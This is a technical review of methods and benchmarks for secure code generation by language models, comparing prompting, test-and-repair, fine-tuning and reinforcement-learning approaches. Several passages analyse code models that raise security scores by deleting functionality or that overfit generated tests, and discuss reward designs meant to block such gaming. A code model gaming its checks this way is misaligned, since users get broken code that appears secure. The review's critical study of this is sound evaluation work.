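| Version | GPT-5, Pass@1 | Qwen-Coder-Plus, Pass@1 |
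|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22.36% | 12.94% |
| SecAwareCoder without tests and repairs | 16.86% | 9.01% |
| SecAwareCoder without threat modelling | 25.80% | 15.29% |
| Full SecAwareCoder | 28.63% | 18.82% |

Without tests and repairs, both models did worse than with a plain prompt. GPT-5's functional and security scores both fell, so the extra planning and advice hadn't just traded one for the other. Adding tests and repairs more than made up for these losses. They also helped without the threat modelling, but less, which suggests that the hypotheses are more useful when the system can check the resulting code.

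These gains are much larger than SecGent's, possibly because of the benchmark. SecAwareCoder's generated tests usually require explicit rejection, as CodeSecEval's rule does. The repairs may therefore get the code model to follow a convention of the benchmark as well as remove flaws. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They also removed both phases together, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the tests and how much from a second attempt.

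### Feedback from an analyser and a fuzzer

*AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that gets its feedback from general searches for flaws. After the code model writes a program, a second language model reviews it and reports any CWE weaknesses it finds. Nunez and colleagues call this reviewer a static analyser, but it is a prompted model without fixed rules. The code model revises the program until the reviewer reports no more weaknesses, for up to four rounds.

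The program then goes to a fuzzer, a tool that runs code on many altered inputs to try to make it fail. A language model supplies the first inputs, and the fuzzer randomly changes them according to their type, by raising or lowering a number or shuffling the characters in a string. It does this 150 times and reports any input that causes a crash.

Nunez and colleagues used GPT-4o to write programs for 121 security tasks and checked them with Bandit, a rule-based analyser for Python. Their system, AutoSafeCoder, reduced the number of programs with a reported flaw from 59 to 44. Almost all of this improvement must have come from its reviewer, because its fuzzer found crashes in only 5 of the 65 programs it processed. On the ordinary HumanEval tasks, the share of working programs fell from 90.9% to 87.8%, and AutoSafeCoder had no functional tests to catch the mistakes.

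Crashes are good evidence of memory errors in C but reveal much less in Python, because a program that writes a forged log entry or runs an extra shell command usually finishes normally. Random changes to a directory name are also unlikely to produce a semicolon followed by a valid command.

A crash detector can penalise good code. In Python, a function that raises an exception to refuse hostile input may look like it has crashed. The code model might then remove the refusal, even though CodeSecEval's tests often require it. This could help explain why AutoSafeCoder did badly when Wang and colleagues tried it on CodeSecEval. With GPT-5, 11.8% of its programs passed the security tests, compared with 25.1% for a plain prompt.

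### Judging what the program did

Many of the mistaken tests had reasonable inputs but the wrong expected result. FALCON, the system that Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, built, avoids this by not asking for an expected result. A language model writes only the attack, a script that calls the program with hostile input. FALCON runs the script and records what the program returned, which errors it raised and what else it did, such as running a command. It then judges the record in three stages:

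1. It looks for crashes caused by memory errors.
2. It applies 21 fixed detectors, which the researchers derived from CWE entries.
3. It asks a language model about any cases that remain unclear.

An attack script can still mislead FALCON, for example by opening a secret file itself and then reporting that the program leaked the contents. FALCON therefore rejects scripts that replace the function under test or carry out the harmful action themselves, and it checks that the recorded harm came from the program.

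Le and colleagues compared this feedback with three alternatives on CWEval, using GPT-5.4 mini and up to five rounds of repair. For each type of feedback, they measured how much the programs improved by that feedback's own standard and how much joint success on the hidden tests changed.

| Feedback | Improvement by its own standard | Change in hidden joint success |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
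| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | None |
| Generated security tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The small fall for generated tests is two of the 119 tasks and could easily be chance. But the repairs had made the programs pass more of the generated tests without making the programs better. This is a concern for SecGent, though the comparison doesn't test its method directly, because the security tests in this experiment came without SecGent's functional test or its retention rule.

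Judging a recorded attack also seems easier than judging source code. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 judged 88.0% of the recordings correctly, but only 61.2% of the programs when it read their code. The fixed detectors and the crash check together reached 97.5% without a language model. The test supplied the attacks, but in ordinary use FALCON has to invent them, so it can miss a weakness that none of its scripts triggers.

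## Training models on weaknesses matched to tasks

Warnings, tests and repairs add work to every request. Fine-tuning does the work once, by adjusting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) using examples of secure code. If it succeeds, the model writes secure code from the task description alone. A team needs access to the weights to fine-tune a model, and has to repeat the process whenever it changes models.

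### Training on a fixed set of weaknesses

SVEN, an early method from 2023, trains a prefix, which is a short series of numbers placed before each request to steer the model toward secure code. The model's weights stay unchanged. The training data contain 803 pairs of programs, each with one vulnerable and one secure version, and cover nine weakness types. SafeCoder, from 2024, instead changes the weights so that the model is more likely to produce ordinary programs and secure repairs, and less likely to produce vulnerable versions.

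SafeCoder learns from flaws that programmers fixed in public projects, but usable examples are rare. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *PROSEC* that a search of 145 million code changes yielded only 465. They think programmers remove most insecure code before it reaches a public project.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Poster*, got around the shortage by repairing code automatically. They took C programs from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems, and used CodeQL to find 37,540 that contained at least one of seven weakness types. They then patched the flaws with handwritten rules, for example by replacing `strcpy` or closing a file the program had left open. They kept the 33,975 programs in which CodeQL found no remaining weaknesses and used them to train four open models.

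The best result came from StarCoder2 7B with a trained prefix. On 68 test tasks, the number of C programs that compiled and had no flaw that CodeQL could find rose from 19 to 43. Part of that rise came from more programs compiling, 54 instead of 35. Among the programs that compiled, the share with no flaw that CodeQL could find rose from 54% to 80%. Chae and colleagues didn't test whether any of the programs did what the task required.

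### Why training can miss rare weaknesses

Ordinary fine-tuning gives every piece of every training program the same importance. It minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(c_t | c_<t, p),

where p is the task, c_t is the next piece of the secure program, c_<t is everything before it, and the sum runs over all N pieces in the training set. A weakness can get lost in this average in two ways. It may occur in few programs, and its repair may take up only a line or two of each.

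In Chae and colleagues' data, CodeQL counted 69,619 unchecked return values but only 86 unclosed files, in 65 programs. A model that learned nothing from the extra lines in those 65 programs would have almost the same average loss.

Having many examples of a flaw isn't enough either. Unchecked return values made up more than half of all the flaws the rules targeted, yet StarCoder2 7B's programs had five of them before training and six after. More programs compiled after training, so the rate fell slightly, but buffer overflows fell from 17 to 1. This may be because replacing `strcpy` with a safer function looks much the same everywhere, whereas checking a return value correctly depends on what the program does with it next. With counts this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

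### ProSec's made-to-measure tasks

ProSec, which Xu, Su and colleagues first described in November 2024, creates training tasks for each weakness because ordinary tasks rarely produce examples. Only about 0.7% of ordinary tasks led the code model to write a flaw that the researchers' static analyser could detect.

ProSec starts with a programming language and a CWE entry, such as Java and cross-site scripting. A general language model describes situations in which a programmer might introduce that weakness, then rewrites ordinary tasks to fit. For example, one ordinary task is to write a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a string. The rewritten task is to write a web application that does this and also displays the original input, so a model writing the code might put a user's text into the page unchecked. ProSec generates 10,000 such tasks per weakness and keeps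 the 2,000 most varied, at a cost of about $5.

In the second step, the model to be trained attempts the tasks several times. When the static analyser finds a flaw, ProSec gives the model a description of it and prompts the model to repair its own code. ProSec then pairs each repair that passes the analyser with the flawed version. The training data therefore consist of mistakes this model makes and repairs it can already write.

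The third step trains the model to prefer the repair. For a task x with repaired code y_w and flawed code y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(β·a(y_w | x) − β·a(y_l | x) − γ),

where a is the average log-probability the model gives to each piece of the code, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β and γ are settings. The loss falls as the repair becomes more probable than the flawed version, by a margin that γ sets.

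A model trained only on these pairs might start cleaning every string it prints, including in command-line programs where that would garble the output. ProSec therefore adds pairs in which the ordinary code is the preferred answer to the ordinary task. These ordinary pairs were essential. With 10% of those available, only 5.9% of the model's programs had a flaw, but its score on ordinary programming fell to 15.3%, and an analyser finds few flaws in code that does very little. With 70% of them, 25.6% of the programs had a flaw and the score was 45.1%.

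ProSec compares its data with SafeCoder's by training the same two models on each. For Phi-3-mini, the share of vulnerable programs was 50.6% before training, 44.7% after training on SafeCoder's data and 33.5% after training on ProSec's. For CodeLlama 7B, the shares were 52.0%, 40.3% and 26.0%. ProSec's set is about seven times larger, which accounts for some of the gap. In a smaller test with Phi-3-mini, the share was 33.1% with SafeCoder's data, 28.9% with a sample of ProSec's data of the same size, and 25.0% with ProSec's full set. Roughly half of ProSec's advantage therefore remained when the sets were the same size.

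Those gains don't show how often the same code was both secure and functional, because ProSec measured security and function on different tasks. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, later scored both on the same tasks. They confirmed that ProSec made CodeLlama 7B's code safer on the benchmark ProSec had used, raising the share of secure code from 64.5% to 77.0%. But the functional score on those tasks, which a language model assigned, fell from 36.3% to 13.9%. CodeLlama's first-attempt score on ordinary Python tasks didn't change, so testing function only on those tasks would have missed the drop. Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they used an outside benchmark, and the drop is too large to dismiss.

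### Learning from the parts that differ

A vulnerable program and its repair are often nearly identical. Localized preference optimisation, a method from 2025, concentrates training on where they differ. If one version builds a database query by joining strings and the other passes the user's value separately, most of the learning comes from those few pieces of code.

The method marks each piece of a program c with m_t = 1 if it differs from the other version and 0 if it doesn't. It then compares the secure program c⁺ with the vulnerable program c⁻:

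s(c, m) = (1/|c|) Σ m_t log P(c_t | c_<t, p)

Δ = β[s(c⁺, m⁺) − s(c⁻, m⁻)].

Training raises Δ, the model's preference for the secure version at the marked places. A second term, with a weight of 0.05 in the experiments below, preserves the model's ability to write the rest of the program. Training this way handles repairs that take up only a line or two, but it does not help with weaknesses missing from the data.

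In July 2026, *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* built on this with a method called SecVecCoder. A task vector is a direction in the model's weights, found by subtracting the original weights from those of a fine-tuned copy. Despite its name, it is unrelated to any description of the programming task. SecVecCoder makes the same change to the model for every request.

It trains one copy of the model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code, then combines them:

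W = W_base + (W_sec − W_base) − 1.5(W_vul − W_base).

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.53 in the secure copy and 0.48 in the vulnerable copy. The new value is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.03, or 0.56. The first addition moves the model toward the secure copy, and the second moves it further away from the vulnerable one. The model then generates code normally, at almost its original speed.

The researchers trained the models on SVEN's 803 pairs. To see whether the benefit carried over to other weaknesses, they tested the models on 12 CodeGuard+ tasks from four CWE types that the pairs don't cover. Joint success rose for all six models, by 2.0 to 39.1 points.

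| Model | Programs that work | Work and are secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 80.0% → 100.0% | 73.3% → 91.7% | 91.6% → 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 41.7% → 80.8% | 36.7% → 75.8% | 88.0% → 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 63.3% → 83.3% | 57.5% → 82.3% | 90.8% → 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 67.7% → 83.3% | 51.3% → 68.7% | 75.8% → 82.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from more programs working. Qwen 7B gained the most, 39.1 points, but nearly nine in ten of its working programs were already secure before training. The training examples were laid out much like the test prompts, so they may have taught the models how to answer. The gain in security is clear on the nine weakness types in the training data, where the secure share of Qwen 7B's working programs rose from 73.9% to 98.8%.

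Some of the "unseen" weaknesses also closely resemble trained ones that have a different CWE number. One buffer overflow task (CWE-119) is to get the array value at a position the user chooses. The trained types include out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), whose first test task is almost the same. The tasks on unsafe loading of stored data and on file permissions are a better test of transfer. SafeCoder, whose training data do include three of the four "unseen" types, beat SecVecCoder by 19 to 30 points on the two StarCoder2 models.

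### Rewards that check each task's weakness

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a task, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The model doesn't need a finished secure program to copy, and the scoring program can check for a different weakness in each task.

Wu and colleagues' SecCoderX is the best-designed example so far. It starts with real vulnerable code, uses a language model to suggest what kinds of software the code might belong to, and generates new tasks for that software that could provoke the same flaw. This produces 24,000 tasks in five languages, and each task is labeled with one of 24 CWE entries. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, judges whether an answer has the labeled weakness. Specifying which entry to look for raised this model's average F1 score, which accounts for both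 missed flaws and false alarms, from 64.0% to 67.9%.

Running functional tests on 24,000 tasks would have meant writing them first. SecCoderX instead compares each answer with the one the model gave before training. Its reward is

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast).

An answer gets r_fmt = 1 for the correct output format and r_vul = 2 if the judge finds it secure. The length score r_len is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, and drops as low as −2 outside that range. The structure score r_ast, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the program's structure is to the original's.

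A secure answer of about the right length with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. An insecure one of the same length earns 2. An empty program in the right format is perfectly secure but earns −3, so the model can't get a high reward by deleting everything.

Wu and colleagues gave each secure program its functional score and each insecure program 0, then averaged the results. Secure programs that pass only some of the functional tests get partial credit, so this isn't quite a measure of joint success. The averages over CWEval and CyberSecEval, a second security benchmark, are as follows.

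| Model | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 20.0% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 28.4% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.5% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 35.8% |

SecCoderX is the only one of the three that helped, and it helped only slightly. On CWEval alone, which uses tests to score both function and security, the two Qwen models gained 3.9 and 1.4 points and CodeLlama lost 0.9. The reward is probably part of the reason, because it favors answers close to the original, which preserves broken programs as well as working ones. Dropping the structure comparison raised the combined score by half a point, because the gain in security slightly outweighed the loss in function.

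Reinforcement learning did less well in an independent comparison. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeCoder and PurpCode, which rewards a model for following security rules, on the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B. On CWEval, 41.2% of the base model's programs both worked and were secure, compared with 40.3% for SafeCoder and 30.3% for PurpCode. Most of PurpCode's failures were programs that did not work, and the share that worked fell from 68.9% for the base model to 51.3%. On BaxBench, which tests complete web applications, both methods scored higher than the base model, with 8.4% for SafeCoder and 4.6% for PurpCode against 3.8%. Patir and colleagues generated one program per task, so small differences mean little.

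A security reward also needs tasks where some answers are more secure than others. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combined a functional reward with a security reward from the Python analyser Bandit, but Bandit reported no flaws in the paper's small evaluation. If every program gets full marks for security, the evaluation can't show that the security reward had any effect.

Security tests for each task would be a more direct reward than a judge's opinion. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such tests in *AuraForge*, but so far they have used them only to choose examples for ordinary fine-tuning. Their 679 tasks come from past security repairs in real projects and cover 177 CWE types. For each task, a language model lists the ways an attack could get in and writes tests for the harm it would do. The tests must fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code.

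The researchers had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, attempt the tasks, and trained the small Qwen3.5-4B on the attempts that passed every test. Joint success rose from 2.1% to 5.9% of 186 Python tasks (about four to eleven tasks) and from zero to 8.5% of 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks (about seven). Choosing the training examples with the projects' own human-written tests instead of the new ones gave nine joint successes in Python and five in JavaScript and TypeScript, two fewer in each set. Much of the improvement again came from more of the code working, as the share of working Python solutions more than doubled.

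### BRACE against fine-tuned models

BRACE works through the prompt, without training the model. In their CyberNative experiments, Xu and colleagues also compared it with four kinds of fine-tuning. BRACE's safe code rate averaged 91.2%. LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of extra weights, had the highest average of the fine-tuning methods at 67.8%. SVEN averaged 64.0% and SafeCoder 43.1%. GoodVibe, which adjusts only the parts of the network most involved in security, averaged 58.0%.

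Averaging LoRA's results by language gives a less one-sided picture.

| Language | LoRA | BRACE |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| Java | 43.5% | 93.1% |
| Python | 70.0% | 93.8% |

LoRA did slightly better than BRACE in C++, where BRACE's full text had confused the smallest model, but far worse in Java. With Gemma 3 12B, LoRA left Java code less safe than a generic security prompt did, at 31.0% against 40.1%. Training seems to have worked well where the tasks kept repeating a few memory mistakes, but this is a guess because Xu and colleagues didn't break the results down by weakness.

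The comparison shows that a team can get safer code on this benchmark without training anything. LoRA, SVEN and GoodVibe even had an advantage, because they had trained on other tasks from CyberNative itself, while SafeCoder had only its own data. But the training sets were small, at a little under 300 tasks per language if the stated two-to-one split is exact, and a larger or more varied set might have closed some of the gap.

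The comparison between BRACE and the fine-tuned models doesn't show that prompting produces more usable programs than training, because the safe code rate measures only security. Xu and colleagues left the fine-tuned models out of their CWEval comparison because CWEval has no training set. BRACE also had help from its larger selector, while the fine-tuned models had no such help. A fairer test would give the fine-tuned models the same warnings.

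### Training a model to make the prediction

*SecPI* also combines training with guidance, by teaching reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to write their own guidance. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solves coding tasks with an instruction to identify possible CWE entries first. The student model is then trained to produce the teacher's reasoning and code when given only the task, so it learns to do the analysis without the instruction.

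The training set was 1,327 ordinary Python problems that a language model had judged to carry some security risk. Training a model with 32 billion parameters cost less than $100. Joint success on CWEval rose for all four models, with the largest gain for QwQ 32B, from 48.2% to 62.2%. Scores also rose in languages other than Python, although the training set contained only Python. On general programming problems, changes in score ranged from a small gain to a loss of 6.8%.

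The trained model's joint success was only 1.5 points higher than that of the untrained QwQ given the teacher's instruction with every request. The main benefit of training was that the model no longer needed the instruction. That could justify a training run for a company whose users write their own prompts, but may not for a team that controls its prompts.

SecPI also tried supplying the right CWE entries, as a perfect selector would. Including them in the untrained model's prompt worked better than any other instruction, but using them to generate training examples worked much worse than letting the teacher find the weaknesses. The teacher took the entries as given and skipped the analysis, so the examples didn't show the student how to identify the weaknesses.

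Training a model only with correct warnings doesn't teach it to question mistaken ones, and real selectors make mistakes. Training on a mixture of tasks with correct, mistaken or no warnings might produce a model that uses a selector's help without depending on it. The studies here didn't try this, and their main results don't include a security-trained model with a selector's warnings in its prompt.

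## Choosing tests and measures that show real improvement

A method can raise a security score without producing better programs. Before comparing methods by their scores, a team should check how each method's developers graded the code and what the test tasks required.

### Why a security score alone misleads

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) gives an extreme example of code that scores better on security because it no longer does its task. The task is to create several text files in a folder and write a random digit into each. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a working program that never checked the folder name, which the researchers count as path traversal (CWE-22). With Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding, the same model kept the imports and the function's first line but no longer created any files. The second program gets full marks for security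 because path traversal is impossible if a program never touches a folder.

Dai and colleagues tested four methods on two large sets of Python tasks, including BigCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, an analyser reported a flaw in 146 of DeepSeek's working programs. Each method changed some of these programs so that the analyser no longer reported a flaw but the program no longer worked. The researchers read these broken programs to find out why.

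| Method | Flaw gone, program broken | Broken by removing code |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 21 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 |

Security scores alone can make a method look better than it is. PromSec rewrites the prompt until an analyser stops finding flaws. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it raised the security scores from two analysers by about nine points each, but the share of programs that passed every functional test fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and joint success fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

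*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026), a later version of the study, reports that many techniques reduce the original model's performance by more than 50%. That describes the worst cases. With GPT-4o, PromSec lowered joint success on BigCodeBench only from 37.7% to 35.6%. The four methods also date from 2023 and 2024, and none has a selector like those in BRACE or SecGent. The results are a good reason to test function and security on the same program, but they don't show that newer methods reduce performance as much.

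### Counting success over several attempts

Code models give different answers to the same request, so researchers often generate several programs per task. They usually summarise the results with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the probability that all k chosen programs fail. Researchers average the result over all tasks. When "pass" means passing both the functional and the security tests, the formula gives joint success over k attempts.

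For example, GPT-OSS-20B wrote five programs for the directory-listing task in Al Mamun and Uddin's prompt-tuning experiment. All five resisted command injection, but only one worked, so n = 5 and c = 1.

| Programs chosen (k) | Probability that all fail | Joint pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 20% |
| 2 | 6/10 | 40% |
| 5 | 0/1 | 100% |

The same five programs can therefore have a joint score of 20% or 100%, depending on k, while their score for security alone is always 100%. The higher joint scores help only a developer who can pick out the good program, which takes reliable functional and security tests. Most developers who ask for a function want the first answer to be right, so pass@1 should be the main measure.

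Differences in the value of k in pass@k also limit comparisons between studies. Xu and colleagues generated ten programs per CWEval task and reported pass@10, so BRACE gets full credit for a task if at least one of the ten programs succeeds. Al Mamun and Uddin's main results for SecGent use pass@1, a much stricter measure.

Dai and colleagues think joint success is too strict, because a program that fails one functional test may need only a small correction. Their alternative, SAFE, gives partial credit. For a single program, it is

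SAFE = secure × (e^p − 1) / (e − 1),

where "secure" is 1 or 0 and p is the share of functional tests passed. A secure program that passes half its functional tests scores 0.38, and an insecure one scores 0. This helps to separate near misses from empty functions, but it shouldn't replace joint success. The header function that rejected browsers' language lists might have passed most of its functional tests and still been unusable.

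Small benchmarks add uncertainty. With 119 independent tasks and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about nine points either way. CWEval's margin is probably wider, because many of its tasks are the same problem in different languages. Comparing two methods on the same tasks is more precise, especially if the researchers report how many tasks each method solved that the other did not.

### How many flaws the grader misses

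Some studies have an analyser or a language model grade each program instead of running security tests. BRACE's safe code rate on CyberNative comes from a small language model, Qwen3 0.6B, which Xu and colleagues trained as a judge. To test the judge, they labelled 142 model-written Python programs by hand, using several language models as a cross-check. The judge's grades matched the labels for 83.8% of the programs, while those of the analyser CodeQL matched for 43.0%.

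Xu and colleagues also give the numbers of true and false positives, but they don't define "positive". It almost certainly means "vulnerable", because the captions describe the detection of defects. This reading also fits their finding that GPT-5.5 called 84% of programs positive in a set where half were vulnerable, since language models without special training tend to report too many flaws.

On that reading, 60 of the 142 programs were vulnerable and 82 were safe. The judge missed 13 of the 60, or 22%, and wrongly flagged 10 of the 82. CodeQL missed 40 and wrongly flagged 41. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a grader's quality, because a grader that called every program safe would have been right 58% of the time, compared with 43% for CodeQL, without finding any flaws.

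Dai and colleagues did a similar check on a small sample of programs that Mistral generated with SVEN. Their published counts cover 21 vulnerable and 21 safe programs.

| Grader | Sample | Vulnerable programs missed | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | Xu and colleagues | 13 of 60 | 10 of 82 |
| Meta's Insecure Code Detector | Xu and colleagues | 19 of 60 | 37 of 82 |
| CodeQL | Xu and colleagues | 40 of 60 | 41 of 82 |
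| CodeQL | Dai and colleagues | 19 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bearer | Dai and colleagues | 12 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Bandit | Dai and colleagues | 18 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Dai and colleagues | 1 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dai and colleagues | 0 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

CodeQL flagged half the safe programs in one sample and none in the other, so its false-positive rate in one study is weak evidence of its rate in the next. Llama found every vulnerable program only because it flagged every program.

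Because the judge makes errors, we can't convert BRACE's reported average safe code rate of 91.2% into a true share of safe programs. If the judge's error rates were the same on all code, a method whose programs were all vulnerable would have a safe code rate of 22%, and one whose programs were all safe would have 88%, which is still below BRACE's average. The judge may raise fewer false alarms on BRACE's code, or the sample of 142 may be too small to measure the judge's error rates precisely.

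BRACE's lead over a generic security prompt is more believable. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every method's code, its errors pull the scores closer together, so they can't explain the 57-point gap. The comparison would be unfair if the judge rated code as secure merely because it looks defensive, since BRACE instructs the model to add defences. Separate hand-labelled samples for each method would help rule this out, but Xu and colleagues report the judge's errors only for the whole sample.

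Analysers also miss some vulnerabilities. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a function that reads a login token from a web request and loads it with Python's `pickle`, which can run code hidden in the data. CodeQL failed to track the data inside a `try` block and reported nothing, while Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged the function. On CyberSecEval, Gadey and colleagues count a program as passing if Meta's detector finds nothing, which gives SEEK a pass rate of 79.5%. The true rate could be quite different because of the detector's errors shown in the table.

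Hand-made labels aren't always right either. Dai and colleagues' main example of a flaw that CodeQL missed is a program that runs a backup script chosen by the user. They call this command injection because the program doesn't check the script for malicious commands. But the task was to run the script provided, so it's debatable whether this is a flaw.

### What the three main benchmarks measure

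CWEval, CodeSecEval and CyberNative supply much of the evidence for task-specific methods, but they reward different behaviour.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 119 tasks, 31 weakness types | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | Functional and security tests |
| CodeSecEval | 255 tasks, 77 weakness types | Python | Functional and security tests |
| CyberNative | 142 test tasks per language in Xu and colleagues' study | C++, Java and Python in that study | No tests; a trained judge in that study |

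Peng and colleagues designed CWEval's security tests to check for the harm itself, so a program can usually pass with any defence that works. But each task tests mainly for one weakness, so a C program that removes line breaks from a log message could pass even if a very long message would overflow its buffer.

CodeSecEval has more tests per task, with an average of 3.6 functional and 4.7 security tests. Wang and colleagues adapted 115 of the tasks from an older collection, SecurityEval, and wrote the other 140 themselves. Each task comes with a secure program that passes all the tests and an insecure one that fails at least one security test.

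The rule that bad input must raise an accepted exception is useful because a function that does nothing returns normally and so fails the security tests. But the rule can also cause safe code to fail.

One adapted task gives the model a line that imports `pickle`, a function called `getPickleData`, and the description "Return deserialized data". A programmer would reasonably write a function that loads pickled data, perhaps with a restricted loader that accepts only plain values such as numbers and text. That function would fail the tests, which require it to read JSON instead and to raise a `ValueError` for any pickled data, including a harmless example that contains only `{"a": 1}`.

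Requirements like these may partly explain why GPT-5, with a plain prompt, passed all the tests for only 3.5% of the adapted tasks, compared with 37.9% of the new ones. The two groups also differ in format and in the weaknesses they cover. A low score on CodeSecEval can therefore mean that the model wrote insecure code, or that it wrote safe code that behaves differently from what the tests require.

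CyberNative pairs each programming request with a safe and an unsafe answer. Xu and colleagues argue that when a request calls for an unsafe function such as `strcpy`, a good assistant should replace it and keep the intended behaviour, which is sensible for users who don't know the risk. But without functional tests, nothing checks whether the model kept that behaviour, so a model that ignores half of such a request can score higher than one that follows it exactly.

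Xu and colleagues count refusals and invalid answers as unsafe, which prevents the easiest way of gaming the measure. However, a short, valid program that does less than the user asked can still count as safe.

### Prompts and labels that give the answer away

Some task descriptions tell the model which security check to add. Wang and colleagues found that one description in LLMSecEval, an older benchmark, includes the sentence "If the index is out of bounds it returns -1". A model can add that check by following instructions, without recognising that reading outside an array is dangerous. In another benchmark, SecRepoBench, the model fills in a missing piece of code, and a nearby comment sometimes explains what the missing check should do.

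Researchers can also give a method information about the answer before testing it. For constrained decoding, Dai and colleagues ran analysers on the original model's code, then looked up the weaknesses they found to choose each task's required or banned phrases. The other methods didn't get this diagnosis. A fair test of a selector gives it only what a user would provide, as Xu and colleagues did with BRACE.

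Even without a leak, CWEval and CodeSecEval suit methods that predict CWE entries, because nearly every task was built around one labelled weakness. A selector can do well by finding the most obvious danger in a short description. Real software often has several dangers at once. The whole-project tasks in *SecProbe* (2026) have a median of six attack paths.

Models may also have seen the tasks in training. Many of SecurityEval's examples come from public pages, including MITRE's catalogue and CodeQL's documentation, and CodeSecEval reuses them. *SECODEPLT* describes one remedy, generating new variants of tasks along with tests that run the code. The new variants make memorised answers less useful, though a model may still recognise the underlying problem.

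### Tessa and colleagues' list of pitfalls

Tessa and colleagues reviewed five methods, including SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, and identified five common problems with how researchers evaluate them:

- They test with clear, cooperative prompts, although real users can be vague and attackers may tamper with the prompt.
- They measure security and function on separate tasks.
- They rely on static analysers to decide what is secure.
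- They use different tasks and analysers, so an 80% security rate for one method isn't comparable with 80% for another.
- They inherit wider problems in language-model research, such as test tasks that appear in training data and conclusions about large models drawn from small ones.

The evidence for the second problem is strong. Tessa and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues' finding that 71.9% of SVEN's programs were secure, but only 29.1% were both secure and working. They call 29.1% an upper bound because more analysers would find more flaws. But more analysers would also raise more false alarms, so the true rate could be higher.

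Their own evidence on prompt wording is weaker. They rephrased one command-injection prompt as a student's question, and SafeCoder's security rate fell from 89.0% to 86.3%, which they describe as minor sensitivity. The new wording also mentions running a shell command, which the original didn't, so the drop may not be due to style alone.

### A checklist for judging a method

1. **Joint success.** Look for pass@1 on hidden tests, with the functional and security scores beside it. Treat a security score on its own as incomplete.
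2. **A generic security prompt as the baseline.** A method has to beat a simple instruction to write secure code. On CyberNative, that instruction alone made commercial models' code far safer, so a comparison with the plain prompt would make almost any security method look impressive.
3. **Equal effort.** If the method gets several model calls or repairs, the baseline should get as many attempts and a fair way to choose between them.
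4. **The grader's mistakes.** If an analyser or a language model decides what is secure, ask how many vulnerable programs it missed and how many safe ones it flagged, separately for each method.
5. **The tasks themselves.** Read ten descriptions with their tests. Check that the description doesn't reveal the defence and that the tests accept any safe program that meets it.
6. **Ordinary work.** Include tasks with no obvious weakness, preferably from the team's own projects, and count how often the method breaks or restricts code that was already fine.

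## How much task-specific methods improve single functions

SecGent, BRACE and SecAwareCoder raise joint success on single functions by 1 to 27 percentage points over a plain prompt, depending on the benchmark and the code model. Any instruction to write secure code, or any extra chance to review and fix the program, would produce part of that gain. The gain from fitting the advice to the task is smaller and harder to measure.

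### SecGent on CWEval

Al Mamun and Uddin tested each method on all 119 CWEval tasks and scored five programs per task. Their simple search adds five CWE entries and a general instruction to write secure code. They also used AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for combining several models, to set up a coder and a reviewer. The reviewer has no security catalogue, but it checks the program against the task and can send it back for up to three rounds.

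| Method | Works, open models | Secure, open models | Joint success, open models | Joint success, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.0% | 54.2% | 51.7% | 81.2% |
| CodeGuarder | 60.1% | 59.6% | 51.9% | 69.6% |
| AutoGen | 79.1% | 62.4% | 59.1% | 87.9% |
| Simple search | 69.5% | 70.4% | 61.9% | 86.6% |
| SecGent | 79.6% | 76.9% | 71.6% | 92.1% |

The open-model columns show averages for four models. In those columns, SecGent leads the simple search by 9.7 points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 15.5%.

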